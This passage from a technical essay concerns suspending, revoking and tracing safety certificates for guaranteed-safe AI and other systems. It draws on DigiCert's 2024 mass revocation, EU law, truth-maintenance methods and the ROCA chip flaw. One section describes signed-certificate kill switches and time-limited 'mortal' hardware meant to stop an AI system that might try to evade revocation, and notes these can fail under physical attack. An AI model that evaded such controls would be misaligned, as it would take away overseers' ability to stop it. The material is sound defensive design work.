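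Suspending a certificate requires less evidence than revoking it. An alarm from a model monitor may be false, but it is reason enough to suspend the certificate if the machines can stop safely, because the only loss from a mistaken suspension is some work. Suspension also suits cases where investigators cannot yet tell whether a brake was slow or a signal was late. Revocation makes sense once they have shown that a premise is false or that the specification leaves out a serious harm, because no further inquiry into the incident could make the old proof sufficient.

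Web certificates, which attest that a website's operator controls its domain name, offer a useful standard of evidence for withdrawal. DigiCert (2024), a large issuer, quotes the industry's rule in *DigiCert Revocation Incident*: an issuer must revoke a certificate if it obtains evidence that its check of the domain "should not be relied upon". The issuer does not need evidence that an attacker has exploited the error. The equivalent rule for a guaranteed-safe system would require withdrawing its certificate on evidence that a premise of the proof is unreliable, without waiting for a second accident. But the web rules do not permit suspension, so an issuer with unresolved doubts has no milder option than revocation.

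No law or standard yet settles who should have the power to stop a guaranteed-safe AI system or withdraw its certificate. A sensible rule would let the people who can act fastest take the steps that are easiest to undo. An operator, or the machine's own monitor, could stop one unit immediately. The certificate's issuer could suspend the whole fleet on preliminary evidence, and revoke its certificates after giving reasons. A public authority should be able to order a suspension or revocation without the issuer's consent. In March 2019, for example, several countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator that had certified it did.

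The developer should be able to request a suspension but not block one, because it has the most to lose from a stoppage. Attackers would want the power to stop a fleet, so machines should act only on messages that carry the issuer's cryptographic signature.

### Getting the decision to the machine

A revocation protects nobody until the machine, or someone in charge of it, learns of it. Issuers have three main ways to arrange this.

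| Method | How it works | What happens if the machine cannot reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Published revocation list | The issuer signs a list of revoked certificates, and machines download it regularly | The machine has only an old list |
| Online status check | The machine asks the issuer about its certificate before starting work | The machine gets no answer |
| Short-lived certificate | The machine must fetch a new certificate every few hours or days, and the issuer can refuse | The old certificate expires |

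Designers who use a revocation list or a status check have to decide what a machine should do when it can't get the information. Web browsers have usually connected to the site anyway, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would make thousands of websites unreachable. But then an attacker who can block the check can also keep the revocation from taking effect. A machine that stops whenever the check fails avoids this problem, but it also stops at every network failure.

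A short-lived certificate lets the machine work offline for a limited time. When it expires, the main controller should lose its permission to drive and the backup should keep its own, rather than the whole machine simply losing power. A warehouse vehicle could drive to a parking bay at 3 m/s and refuse new jobs. A grid controller could hand over to its backup for as long as necessary and alert its operators. The machine also needs a clock that nobody can turn back, or an expired certificate could become valid again.

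Dalrymple and colleagues propose a limited authorisation period that does the same for the deployment as a whole. When the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A short period also makes the proof easier, because the proof has to cover less time.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building such limits into the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues cite it for provably time-limited, or "mortal", AI hardware and for remote-operated kill switches. The general mechanism is a "provable contract", which is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action. If the rule requires a recent signature from the issuer, a chip without one will not run, whatever its owner or software tries to do. A "meta-contract" controls who may change the rule, for example by requiring a vote.

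Requiring a signature for a chip to run is an attractive way to deal with an operator who ignores a revocation, or with an AI system that might try to get round one. However, the claim that the chip cannot run without a signature depends on a model of the chip, which may leave out a physical attack. A chip that stops abruptly is also the wrong design for a moving vehicle, so the reauthorisation rule should cover the processor that runs the main controller, with the backup on separate hardware that continues to work.

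### How long a certificate should last

Suppose each of the 10,000 vehicles has a 24-hour certificate. The issuer learns of a fault and stops renewing certificates, but its revocations never reach the vehicles. If this happens at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate has 12 hours left on average, so the fleet runs for an average of 10,000 × 12 = 120,000 unit-hours after the issuer stops trusting the proof. With 90-day certificates, the average time left is 45 days, or 1,080 hours, and the total is 10.8 million unit-hours.

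To estimate the number of collisions, the engineers need to know how often the fault causes one. If it causes one per million hours of operation, they should expect 0.12 collisions with the short certificates and 10.8 with the long ones.

Short-lived certificates make the fleet more dependent on the issuer. Suppose the issuer's servers go down for 48 hours, the certificates expire at evenly spread times, and each vehicle tries to renew only when its certificate expires. The shorter the certificates' lifetime, the larger the share of vehicles that lose theirs during the outage, and if the lifetime is 48 hours or less, the whole fleet does.

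| | 24-hour certificates | 90-day certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure if revocation never arrives | 120,000 unit-hours | 10.8 million unit-hours |
| Vehicles that stop during a 48-hour outage | 10,000 | About 222 |
| Work lost by the end of the outage | 360,000 unit-hours | About 5,300 unit-hours |

If the fleet suffers one such fault and one such outage a year, the short certificates prevent about 10.7 million unit-hours of exposure but lose about 355,000 unit-hours of work. They are worth having if an hour of exposure does at least a thirtieth as much harm as an hour of stoppage. For vehicles that carry boxes near people, whether it does depends heavily on how dangerous the fault is. For machines that deliver medicine or electricity, an hour of stoppage may do more harm than an hour of operation with a doubtful proof.

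Vehicles can also renew early. If they fetch a new 24-hour certificate every 12 hours, they always have at least 12 hours left, so a shorter outage stops none of them. This raises the average exposure from 120,000 to 180,000 unit-hours, which seems worthwhile.

The calculation so far puts long certificates at a disadvantage because it assumes that revocation fails completely. Suppose instead that revocation stops 99% of the vehicles after one hour and never reaches the other 1%. With 90-day certificates, the first group contributes 9,900 unit-hours and the second 108,000. The total is close to what 24-hour certificates achieve with no revocation at all. Most of the remaining exposure comes from 100 vehicles, so it would be worth sending someone to find them. If an attacker is blocking the revocation messages, those 100 may also be the most dangerous vehicles in the fleet.

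### DigiCert's mass revocation

These figures assume that the issuer acts as soon as it learns of the fault. In July 2024, DigiCert missed a strict deadline for doing so. The case shows what can happen when an issuer has to withdraw tens of thousands of certificates at once, although web certificates involve no proof of safety.

Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert checks that the customer controls the domain. The customer can show this by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public address records. In one version of this check, the value has to begin with an underscore. In August 2019, DigiCert began moving to new software, and one path through it neither added the underscore nor checked for it. DigiCert says its tests missed the error because they covered workflows but not the content of the value. In June 2024, a redesign of the customer interface happened to fix the problem,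 which no one had noticed. DigiCert found the error only after an outsider asked about the random values, and its first investigation found nothing wrong.

The industry's rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the delay, gives the timeline (in UTC):

- At 02:17 on 29 July, DigiCert published a preliminary report of the fault.
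- At 22:36, it told customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours.
- At 11:33 on 30 July, it learned that a customer had asked a court to stop it.
- At 19:01, the court issued a temporary restraining order.
- At 19:52, DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone, to 19:30 on 3 August.

DigiCert took five days instead of one to revoke 83,267 web certificates. Rowley earlier reported that the fault affected 6,807 customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks and healthcare services who said they could not replace their certificates in time without interruptions. On 30 July, the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned in its alert *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocations might disrupt websites and applications.

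DigiCert spent the first 20 hours finding the certificates and contacting their owners. The only team with the right access to the data was not readily available at first. DigiCert's records did not show which customers had used an underscore, so it revoked every certificate that might be affected, including some that were probably fine.

After DigiCert decided to make an exception for one customer, many others claimed exceptional circumstances too. It tried to identify the real emergencies but was overwhelmed, and on 1 August it gave nearly everyone until the final deadline. According to Rowley, the delay happened mainly because most customers still replaced their certificates by hand. Some had also mistaken DigiCert's warning email for phishing.

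People disagreed about how serious the fault was. DigiCert told the public that the chance of a random value matching a real domain was practically negligible. A commenter on Rowley's earlier report replied that this missed the purpose of the underscore. Some services let anyone create a subdomain, and they can block names that begin with an underscore to stop users from obtaining certificates for the service's own domain. Without the underscore, this protection fails, and an attacker would not need a chance match. DigiCert had to carry out the revocation and was also describing the danger to the public, which is a good reason to set the standard of evidence before an incident.

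Google's Chrome team, which decides what certificate issuers its browser trusts, told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The Chrome team later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties. Another commenter thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have prevented the court order, but withdrawing a certificate without warning would be reckless for machines that have no safe backup.

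A member of the Chrome team made a more promising suggestion that an issuer which checks each domain in several independent ways may not have to revoke a certificate when one of those checks turns out to be flawed. A guaranteed-safe deployment could similarly use two proofs that rest on different premises, each sufficient by itself, so that the certificate could remain valid if one premise were refuted. Two proofs that both assume braking of 5 m/s² would not help, because both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

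DigiCert's customers could get replacement certificates as soon as they had repeated the domain check, but the operator of a guaranteed-safe system may have to wait months for a corrected model and a new proof. The pressure to delay a revocation would therefore probably be much greater. Certifying the backup mode separately in advance would help, because the issuer could then withdraw permission for full operation without ending the service.

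Since then, the web has moved towards shorter-lived certificates. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree their rules, voted to reduce the maximum life of a web certificate, which was then 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. DigiCert had supported a 90-day limit, arguing that frequent renewal forces customers to automate it. Certificates that last no more than a week are exempt from the 24-hour revocation rule because they soon expire anyway.

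If revocation failed, the warehouse fleet would still have an average of 5.6 million unit-hours of exposure under a 47-day certificate, and 840,000 under a seven-day one. Customers would still press the issuer to keep renewing short certificates. But if the issuer did nothing, a fleet with a short certificate would soon have to stop, whereas one with a long certificate would keep running.

### What EU law provides

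The EU AI Act lets notified bodies withdraw certificates. Notified bodies are independent organisations that assess high-risk systems before they go on the market. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, and up to four years for the other high-risk uses the Act lists, such as biometrics. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and there must be a way to appeal.

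Many high-risk systems will have no such certificate, because providers assess their own systems for most of the uses on the Act's list, including employment and education. Withdrawal then depends on Articles 20 and 79. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority can order the same kinds of action, normally with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

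Article 82 also lets an authority require action against systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. It is the provision that best fits a wrong specification, like the one that left out the crate on the warehouse vehicle.

These powers will be of little use for some time, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

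The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, the EUCC, has more detailed rules on suspension. It has applied since 27 February 2025 to products such as chips and smart cards, and its certificates normally last up to five years. If a certified product no longer conforms, the holder gets up to 30 days to propose a remedy. In an emergency, or if the holder does not cooperate, the certification body can suspend the certificate without waiting. A suspension can last up to 42 days, or up to one year in total if the national authority extends it. The holder must tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it. The body that issued the certificate can also withdraw it permanently.

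An EUCC suspension is a public warning with a time limit. It does not invalidate the certificate or switch anything off, and the AI Act does not require a machine to check its certificate while running. An issuer who wanted a withdrawal to stop the machines could pair a legal certificate that lasts for years with a 24-hour token that each machine has to renew. The issuer's servers would renew the tokens automatically as long as the legal certificate stood, and would stop renewing them once the issuer suspended it.

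## Tracing the other systems and proofs that relied on the error

Once investigators have shown that a premise is false, at least one certificate must be withdrawn. Others may rest on the same premise or on a result derived from it. Investigators have to search records to find them, so how many they find depends heavily on what people wrote down before the accident.

### What to record in advance

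For every certificate, the issuer should keep a dependency record listing everything the certificate relies on that might later prove wrong.

| What to record | Example for the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| World model | Warehouse model, version 3 |
| Safety specification and its definitions | No collision with a stationary obstacle, where an obstacle is anything over 10 cm tall |
| Assumptions, with the evidence for each | Braking of at least 5 m/s², from a test on a dry floor |
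| Tools | Versions of the proof checker, compiler and runtime |
| Earlier results | The certificate for the range sensor |
| Deployments | Serial number, software version and site of every vehicle |

The record should identify each file by both its version number and a fingerprint, which is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. The fingerprint changes when the contents change, even if someone edits the file and forgets to update the version number.

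Records should include the tools, even though they rarely fail. Without a record of which machines used which version of Lean, an issuer who heard about the overflow bug in its runtime would have had to inspect every machine.

The list of deployments is probably the hardest to keep up to date. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of security certificates for IT products, points out that a vendor who sells through intermediaries may be unable to contact the people using a faulty product. The vendor may also have reasons not to hurry. A fleet with 24-hour certificates avoids much of this problem, because every vehicle contacts the issuer to renew.

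### Following a false assumption

With these records, the issuer can trace an error in four steps:

1. Mark the assumption as false.
2. Find every result and certificate that used it, then everything that used those, and continue until nothing new turns up.
3. Suspend every certificate on the list, and stop relying on the results.
4. Restore anything that has another valid justification. Repeat this step, because restoring one result may allow the issuer to restore others that cite it.

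Whatever remains suspended at the end has lost its support, and the issuer can revoke it.

This method comes from early AI research on truth maintenance, the problem of updating a computer's beliefs when one of them turns out to be wrong. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the justifications for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. When a belief goes out, the program finds the beliefs that depended on it and checks which still have a justification that holds.

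Suspending all the affected certificates before restoring any prevents them from justifying each other. Suppose a lift's certificate can rest on either the false assumption or a nearby door's certificate, and the door's certificate relies on the lift's. An engineer who checked them one at a time would keep both, because each would still have the other as support. If the issuer suspends both first, neither can be restored, because nothing outside the pair still supports them. Doyle's program rules out circular support for the same reason.

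Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that does more of the tracing in advance by labeling each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions sufficient to derive it. Suppose a conclusion follows from A1 and A4 together, or from A2 alone. If A1 turns out to be false, the program removes the first set, and the conclusion still follows from A2. This makes tracing very fast, but the labels can become enormous because the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption.

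### Four certificates in the warehouse

Suppose a recording of weak braking has shown that assumption A1, braking of at least 5 m/s², is false. The issuer has four certificates on file:

| Certificate | What it covers | What its record lists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The vehicle stops before hitting an obstacle | A1 | Falls |
| C2 | The backup controller can stop the vehicle from 3 m/s | A2, braking of at least 2 m/s² | Stands |
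| C3 | The traffic scheduler lets people cross an aisle only if they are safe from oncoming vehicles | C1 | Falls |
| C4 | The vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s | The shared model file, which includes A1 | Stands after a re-check |

The issuer traces A1 to C1, then to C3, which cites C1, and to C4, whose model file includes A1. It suspends all three. C2 relies on A2, which the engineers tested separately on an oily floor, so the vehicles can keep working at 3 m/s.

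C3 is the certificate people are most likely to miss. The scheduler lets someone cross if the nearest vehicle is at least 14 m away, and its engineers relied on C1 to show that the vehicle could stop in that distance. Their files contain no braking figure, so searching them for A1 would find nothing. But a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 14.5 m to stop, so the scheduler could let someone cross in front of a vehicle that can't stop in time.

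C4's proof shows that the controller cuts the motor before the vehicle reaches 10 m/s. The proof depends on how hard the motor can accelerate the vehicle, not on the brakes. A1 is in the model file only because all the warehouse's proofs share that file. When the engineers delete A1 and rerun the checker, the proof still passes, so the issuer restores C4.

Neither C1 nor C3 has another justification, so the issuer revokes both, and the engineers can start repairing their proofs. If the scheduler's engineers had also used C2 to prove the scheduler safe for vehicles limited to 3 m/s, the issuer could have restored C3 for those vehicles.

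### Which assumptions a proof needs

An issuer with thousands of certificates would want to know in advance which assumptions each proof needs. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) gives a way to find them when the model is a list of statements that all hold at every step. If a tool has proved that a safety property P always holds in the model, an inductive validity core is any subset of the statements that is enough to prove P. A core is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough.

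Their example is a program that computes a number from its input and its last output, takes the absolute value, and adds this to a running total. The total is never negative, whatever the first computation does, so a minimal core omits that computation. An analysis that only tracked which values feed into which would keep it, because its result feeds into the total.

Each statement in a model rules out some behaviours, so deleting one makes the model allow more of them. If P follows without A1, the proof covers braking of any strength, including the weak braking that actually happened, which is why C4 remains valid.

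The obvious way to find a minimal core is to delete one statement at a time, leaving it out if P can still be proved. This takes a separate proof attempt for each statement, and some attempts may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues start from the existing proof instead. A proof by induction usually needs extra lemmas, so their algorithm finds the lemmas that P needs, then the lemmas that those need, and so on. It then uses the solver to find which of the model's statements the whole collection relies on.

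They tested the algorithm on 476 models, which included hardware designs, avionics and medical devices but no guaranteed-safe AI systems. With the best of four solvers, finding a core added 17% to the proof time on average. The cores were about 21% larger than minimal ones, although one was more than eight times the minimal size. Guaranteeing a minimal core added about 32 times the original proof time on average, and the process timed out on some of the larger models.

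An oversized core is tolerable here. If it includes the false assumption when the proof doesn't need it, the result is an unnecessary suspension. The issuer can't mistakenly clear a proof that did need the false assumption, because the statements in the core are always enough to prove the result by themselves.

A property may have more than one core. Suppose two switches both start on and stay on, and the property is that at least one of them is on. The statement that the first stays on is enough to prove this, and so is the statement that the second does. If a tool reported the first statement and that switch turned out to be unreliable, the property would still follow from the second. So finding A1 in a core doesn't show that A1 is needed to prove the property, and engineers should try to prove it without A1 before giving up. De Kleer's labels would list both cores.

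In practice, different solvers and proof methods mostly produced similar cores. Ghassabani and colleagues measured how far the cores for each model differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average difference was 0.026, but one pair differed by 0.878. They suspect that a model sometimes has several different cores because its design is fault-tolerant, as with the two switches.

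The result also depends on how people write the model. If one statement combines the assumptions that the brakes engage within 0.2 s and that they then slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² or more, the core of a proof that uses only the delay will still include the whole statement. Traces are more useful when engineers write each assumption as a separate statement.

A more serious limit is that a core contains only the assumptions the proof uses, so it doesn't show when engineers accepted one assumption because of another. Suppose nobody had tested A2 on an oily floor, and the engineers had added it to the backup's model as a separate assumption only because brakes that always give 5 m/s² must also give 2 m/s². C2's core would contain A2 but not A1, so C2 would pass a re-check with A1 deleted, even though the engineers had lost their only reason to believe A2. The recording of 4 m/s² is consistent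 with A2, but one stop on one patch of floor doesn't show that the brakes will always give 2 m/s².

If the engineers had derived A2 from A1 inside the prover, the algorithm would have followed the lemma back to A1. When the reasoning is in a test report or an engineer's head, only the dependency record can connect A2 to A1. The record should therefore include the evidence for each assumption, and the issuer should trace through that evidence as well as the proofs. I expect people to do this part worst, because no checker flags the omission.

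### Human reviews that have gone out of date

A certificate also relies on people's judgement that the specification means what they intended. Suppose reviewers approved the warehouse specification when "obstacle" meant anything over 10 cm tall, and someone later changed the definition to 30 cm. The specification's wording would stay the same and the proof might still pass, but the reviewers' approval would not cover the new meaning.

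Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool that detects this in Lean. When a reviewer approves a statement, ProofPatch stores a fingerprint of it. The tool computes this after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in everything the text leaves implicit. It also combines the fingerprints of the definitions that the statement uses:

R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)})

F(d) is the fingerprint of the statement or definition d itself, D(d) is the set of definitions in the project that d refers to directly, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Because R(d) includes R(u) for each definition u in D(d), a change to any definition that d depends on, even indirectly, also changes R(d). External libraries are not in D(d), so ProofPatch records their versions separately and sends every review of a file back if a version changes.

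In one example, the function clamp forces a number into a given range, and score uses clamp to keep a result between 0 and 100. Someone rewrites clamp so that it gives different answers when the range is empty. All the proofs still pass, but ProofPatch sends back six of the seven stored reviews, including reviews of two theorems about score that never mention clamp.

Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to files in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They gave every theorem in the earlier versions an invented approval, 12,898 in total, and compared ProofPatch with tools that look only at the text:

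| What the tool compares | Reviews sent back | Sent back needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Text of the statement and of everything it names | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| The same, plus the surrounding settings | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Text of the whole file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch fingerprints | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch's two zeros are less impressive than they look, because Che and colleagues use the same test as ProofPatch to decide whether a review is out of date. Both count it as out of date when Lean no longer treats the old and new versions as equal. At least 26 of the 118 reviews that ProofPatch sent back concerned theorems that still stated the same facts, because someone had replaced a definition with an equivalent one that Lean's quick check could not recognise. The poor results for text comparison are more informative. The text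 of 78 of the 118 theorems had not changed, so a reviewer reading a list of edits would have had no reason to look at them.

The approvals were synthetic and the subject was mathematics, so the study can't show how often this would happen with safety specifications. But AI agents may soon edit those specifications, which makes it more important to detect changes in meaning. ProofPatch can also lock a statement so that nobody can change it without approval. In 344 runs with an AI agent, including some in which it was asked to prove false statements, no change to a locked statement got through.

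ProofPatch tracks what a statement refers to but not what its proof used, because the reviewer judged only the statement. Engineers tracing a false assumption also need to know what the proof used. In Lean, they can write A1 as a condition in the theorem, where anyone can see it, or declare it as an axiom, so that Lean can list every theorem whose proof relies on it.

### Storing proofs so that an assumption can be withdrawn

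ARIA is paying for software that could keep many of these records automatically. In February 2025, it offered £14.2 million for teams to build a version-control system for world models and safety specifications, and tools to help people update them when someone finds a counterexample. ARIA also asked its theory teams to work out how to represent incremental changes, or "patches", to models and proofs.

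Ammann describes plans for a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof it can check. It would keep a history of how people and AI agents arrived at each result, including failed attempts. It would check additions incrementally, without rechecking the whole database.

Adding a premise leaves existing proofs valid. If the engineers add that the warehouse floor is level, everything they had proved without that fact still follows. Adding a premise is therefore safe unless it contradicts an old one. In that case the old proofs still pass, but any claim can be proved, including a false claim of safety.

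Withdrawing a fact is harder than adding one. If the database contains A1 as a fact and the engineers delete it, every theorem whose proof used A1 loses its support. Ammann describes additions but not withdrawals, so the following is my inference. The database would need to record which proofs used each fact, so that it could reopen those and leave the rest alone. The history already planned for the database might provide this, as long as it includes each proof's premises as well as who wrote the proof and when.

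A better design would store the theorem "if A1 holds, the vehicle stops in time" instead of storing A1 as a fact. The theorem remains true even if A1 turns out to be false. A separate table would contain the assumptions that people currently accept, and each certificate would list the ones it needs. Withdrawing A1 would then change one entry in the table and suspend the certificates that depend on it, without altering any theorem. This is essentially de Kleer's method.

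### The ROCA flaw

In 2017, researchers at the Czech centre CRoCS found a flaw, known as ROCA, in software that the chip maker Infineon supplied for generating RSA keys. The flaw made it possible to calculate a private key, which its owner must keep secret, from the matching public key, which anyone may see. According to CRoCS's web page *ROCA*, the flaw had been in chips with high-level security certificates since at least 2012. Those certificates rest mainly on laboratory evaluation rather than proof, but tracing the other systems that relied on the error is the same problem in both cases.

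The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The chips were in laptops, access cards and passports, and in identity documents from at least ten places besides Estonia. The authority counted 800,000 Estonian ID cards with the flaw, while SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability* gives 760,000 in its title.

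Estonia used its ID card for close to 5,000 public and private services, so the country could not simply stop using the card. It suspended the cards' certificates and let people renew them online. This worked partly because the cards also contained other cryptographic software. In the tracing method's terms, the cards had another valid justification available, but it applied only after people updated their cards.

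On 20 June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider sent all EU members a warning about the flaw. As Janovsky and colleagues recount in *sec-certs*, the warning listed two affected smart-card products and the company that had assembled them, but not the maker of the chip. The Estonian government did not realise that its own cards were at risk until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with them. The authority later concluded that the official warning systems suited incidents that had already caused harm, but did not work well for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

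Janovsky and colleagues tried to retrace the problem from the June warning, using certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The certificates of the two named products cited two Infineon chips, both with version 1.02.013 of the faulty software. They followed references back from those chips to more than 100 other certificates.

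Estonia's card was not among them. It used a different certified chip with the same faulty software. The researchers had followed the dependencies correctly, but they had started from the chips rather than the software. If a dependency record had listed each chip's software version, they could have started from the software and found the Estonian card. In the warehouse, the issuer could likewise trace everything that used the vehicle's world model and miss a forklift whose separate model took its braking figure from the same faulty test.

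A public database of known flaws would not have been enough either. When Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products to the main American database, they linked only 16 smart cards to the ROCA flaw. They note that the smart-card industry does not report flaws mainly through this database.

### Mapping references between certificates

Common Criteria has no central list of dependencies between certified products. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, built one by searching the documents of 5,394 certified products for the identifiers of other certificates. They found 2,712 references.

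A reference can mean that a product contains another product, or merely that it replaces an older version. To tell these apart, the researchers labelled 400 references by hand and trained a classifier on half of them. They expect its labels to be right about 90% of the time. At that rate, if the errors are independent, the chance of labelling a chain of three links correctly is only 73%, and the chance falls further for longer chains.

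Dependence was concentrated in a few products. Seventy-seven other products relied directly or indirectly on an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, more than on any other product. In November 2023, 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates relied on at least one of the ten products with the most dependents. Outside smart cards and related devices, fewer than 3% of products cited another as a component. These products may still have had components in common, since an operating system can contain a great deal of uncertified software.

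A reference is evidence, but not proof, that a product is exposed to a flaw. When the researchers checked 245 references by hand in a set of smaller groups, 69% were to a component that the product used as a whole. In the remaining cases, a flaw may not carry over, and even a product that contains the faulty chip may not use the function that fails. The issuer of a safety certificate should still suspend it first and check afterwards, as with C4, provided the machines have a safe way to stop.

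Old dependencies also persist after a certificate lapses. The researchers looked at 268 products that other products still relied on when their certificates were archived, which normally happens after five years. On average, active products kept relying on them for more than a year. In one case, four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered, and evaluators then reused their results to issue new certificates quickly. A certificate released later for an electronic passport application still cites the compromised components.

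The researchers suggest that this may be a mistake in the documents, or that the flaw may have become public after the evaluation but before the final certificate was issued. An issuer of safety certificates could catch either problem by comparing each new dependency record with the current list of suspensions just before signing.

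## Checking whether an old proof covers the corrected world model

Once investigators have found a false premise, engineers can start correcting the world model. A new proof may take months, so they should first check whether the old one covers the corrected model.

The basic rule is containment. A safety proof covers every behaviour its world model allows, so it also covers any model that allows only some of those behaviours. Suppose the engineers learn that the warehouse vehicle's brakes always engage within 0.15 s, instead of 0.2 s. The corrected model rules out some slow stops and adds nothing, so the old proof still shows that the vehicle stops in time. (The rule works only for claims about all behaviours. A proof that the vehicle can always find some route to the loading bay might fail, because the correction might remove the behaviour that opened the route.)

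Containment rarely helps after a failure. If a recording shows something the old model did not allow, the corrected model has to allow it and so can't fit inside the old one. For example, the old warehouse model allows only braking of 5 m/s² or more, and the corrected model has to include the 4 m/s² in the recording. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using a model that allows more than can really happen, which is less likely to need this kind of correction.

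Engineers can sometimes change the world instead of the model. If they resurface the floor and fit better brake pads so that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or more, the old model becomes true and the old proof applies again. Chapar's developers suggested a similar remedy when they proposed giving up the unreliable network protocol. But the engineers have already been wrong about the braking figure once, so they would need better evidence for it now.

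If the world stays as it is, the corrected model allows more behaviors than the old one, so the engineers have to look for other ways to reuse their work.

### How much the margin can absorb

The warehouse vehicle travels 2 m before its brakes engage, then another 50/b metres while braking from 10 m/s at b m/s². Its controller keeps a gap of 14 m.

| Weakest braking in the corrected model | Distance needed to stop | Is a 14 m gap enough? |
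|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (the old figure) | 12 m | Yes, with 2 m to spare |
| 4.5 m/s² | 13.1 m | Yes, with 0.9 m to spare |
| About 4.17 m/s² | 14 m | Only just |
| 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | No |

Solving 2 + 50/b = 14 gives the limit, b = 50/12, or about 4.17 m/s². If the corrected figure is 4.5 m/s², the engineers can repeat the old calculation with the new number, and the vehicle can keep driving as before.

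The margin works here because the old argument covered a larger model than its premises stated. The engineers assumed braking of 5 m/s², but the same reasoning holds for any braking of 4.17 m/s² or more. If they had proved that stronger theorem, a correction to 4.5 m/s² would have passed by containment. It would be sensible to work out such limits before deployment and record them next to each assumption in the dependency record. After a failure, the issuer could then compare the corrected value with the recorded limit instead of waiting for the engineers to reconstruct the argument.

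Limits worked out for one assumption at a time can mislead, because errors in all the assumptions reduce the same margin. The vehicle can stop within the available 14 m if only one correction applies: it needs 13 m if the brakes take 0.3 s to engage instead of 0.2 s, or 13.1 m if they give 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². If both corrections are right, it needs 3 + 11.1 = 14.1 m and hits the obstacle. The record should therefore give the whole condition, which for this vehicle is 10 × delay + 50/b ≤ 14, where b is the braking deceleration.

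With braking at 4 m/s², the engineers have to change how the vehicle drives. They could increase the gap to 14.5 m, or keep the 14 m gap and cap the speed. From speed v, the vehicle needs 0.2v + v²/8 metres to stop, which is just under 14 m when v is 9.8 m/s. That cap reduces the speed by only 2%, but either change leaves almost no margin, so the next correction will probably stop the fleet again.

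The table also relies on weaker braking always being worse. That is true for collisions, but under a specification that protected people from sliding crates, strong braking would be the dangerous case. Discovering that the brakes sometimes give 8 m/s² would not affect the proof about collisions, but it might invalidate a proof about the crates.

### Re-checking an old invariant

Many safety proofs rest on an invariant, which has to meet three conditions:

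1. It holds when the system starts.
2. Every step the model allows preserves it.
3. No unsafe state satisfies it.

For systems with continuous motion, engineers often write the invariant as a barrier function, which separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives a robust version, whose conditions have to hold for every input the surroundings can supply. (Control engineers call these functions barrier certificates, although nobody issues them and they authorise nothing.)

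If a correction changes only which steps the world can take, it does not affect conditions 1 and 3. The engineers have already checked condition 2 for the old steps, so they need to check it only for the steps that the correction adds. This usually takes much less work than finding a new invariant, because the checker tests an existing formula instead of searching for one.

The warehouse vehicle shows how this check works and how it can go wrong. Fulton and Platzer prove that a braking car is safe using the invariant that the distance left to the obstacle, D, is greater than v²/(2B), where v is the speed and B is the braking rate. For the warehouse vehicle, B = 5, so D should be at least v²/10. While the vehicle brakes at b m/s², D shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate vb/5. The invariant still holds if v²/10 shrinks at least as fast as D, which requires b to be at least 5.

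At 4.5 m/s², the old invariant fails the re-check, even though the vehicle stops with 0.9 m to spare. A failed re-check shows that this invariant no longer proves safety, but the system may still be safe.

In this case the engineers can keep the form of the invariant and change the constant. With B = 4.5, the invariant becomes D ≥ v²/9. Braking of 4.5 m/s² or more preserves it, and it still rules out a collision. Because the invariant has changed, the engineers must also check that it holds when the brakes engage. It does, since D is 12 m and v²/9 is 11.1 m at that moment.

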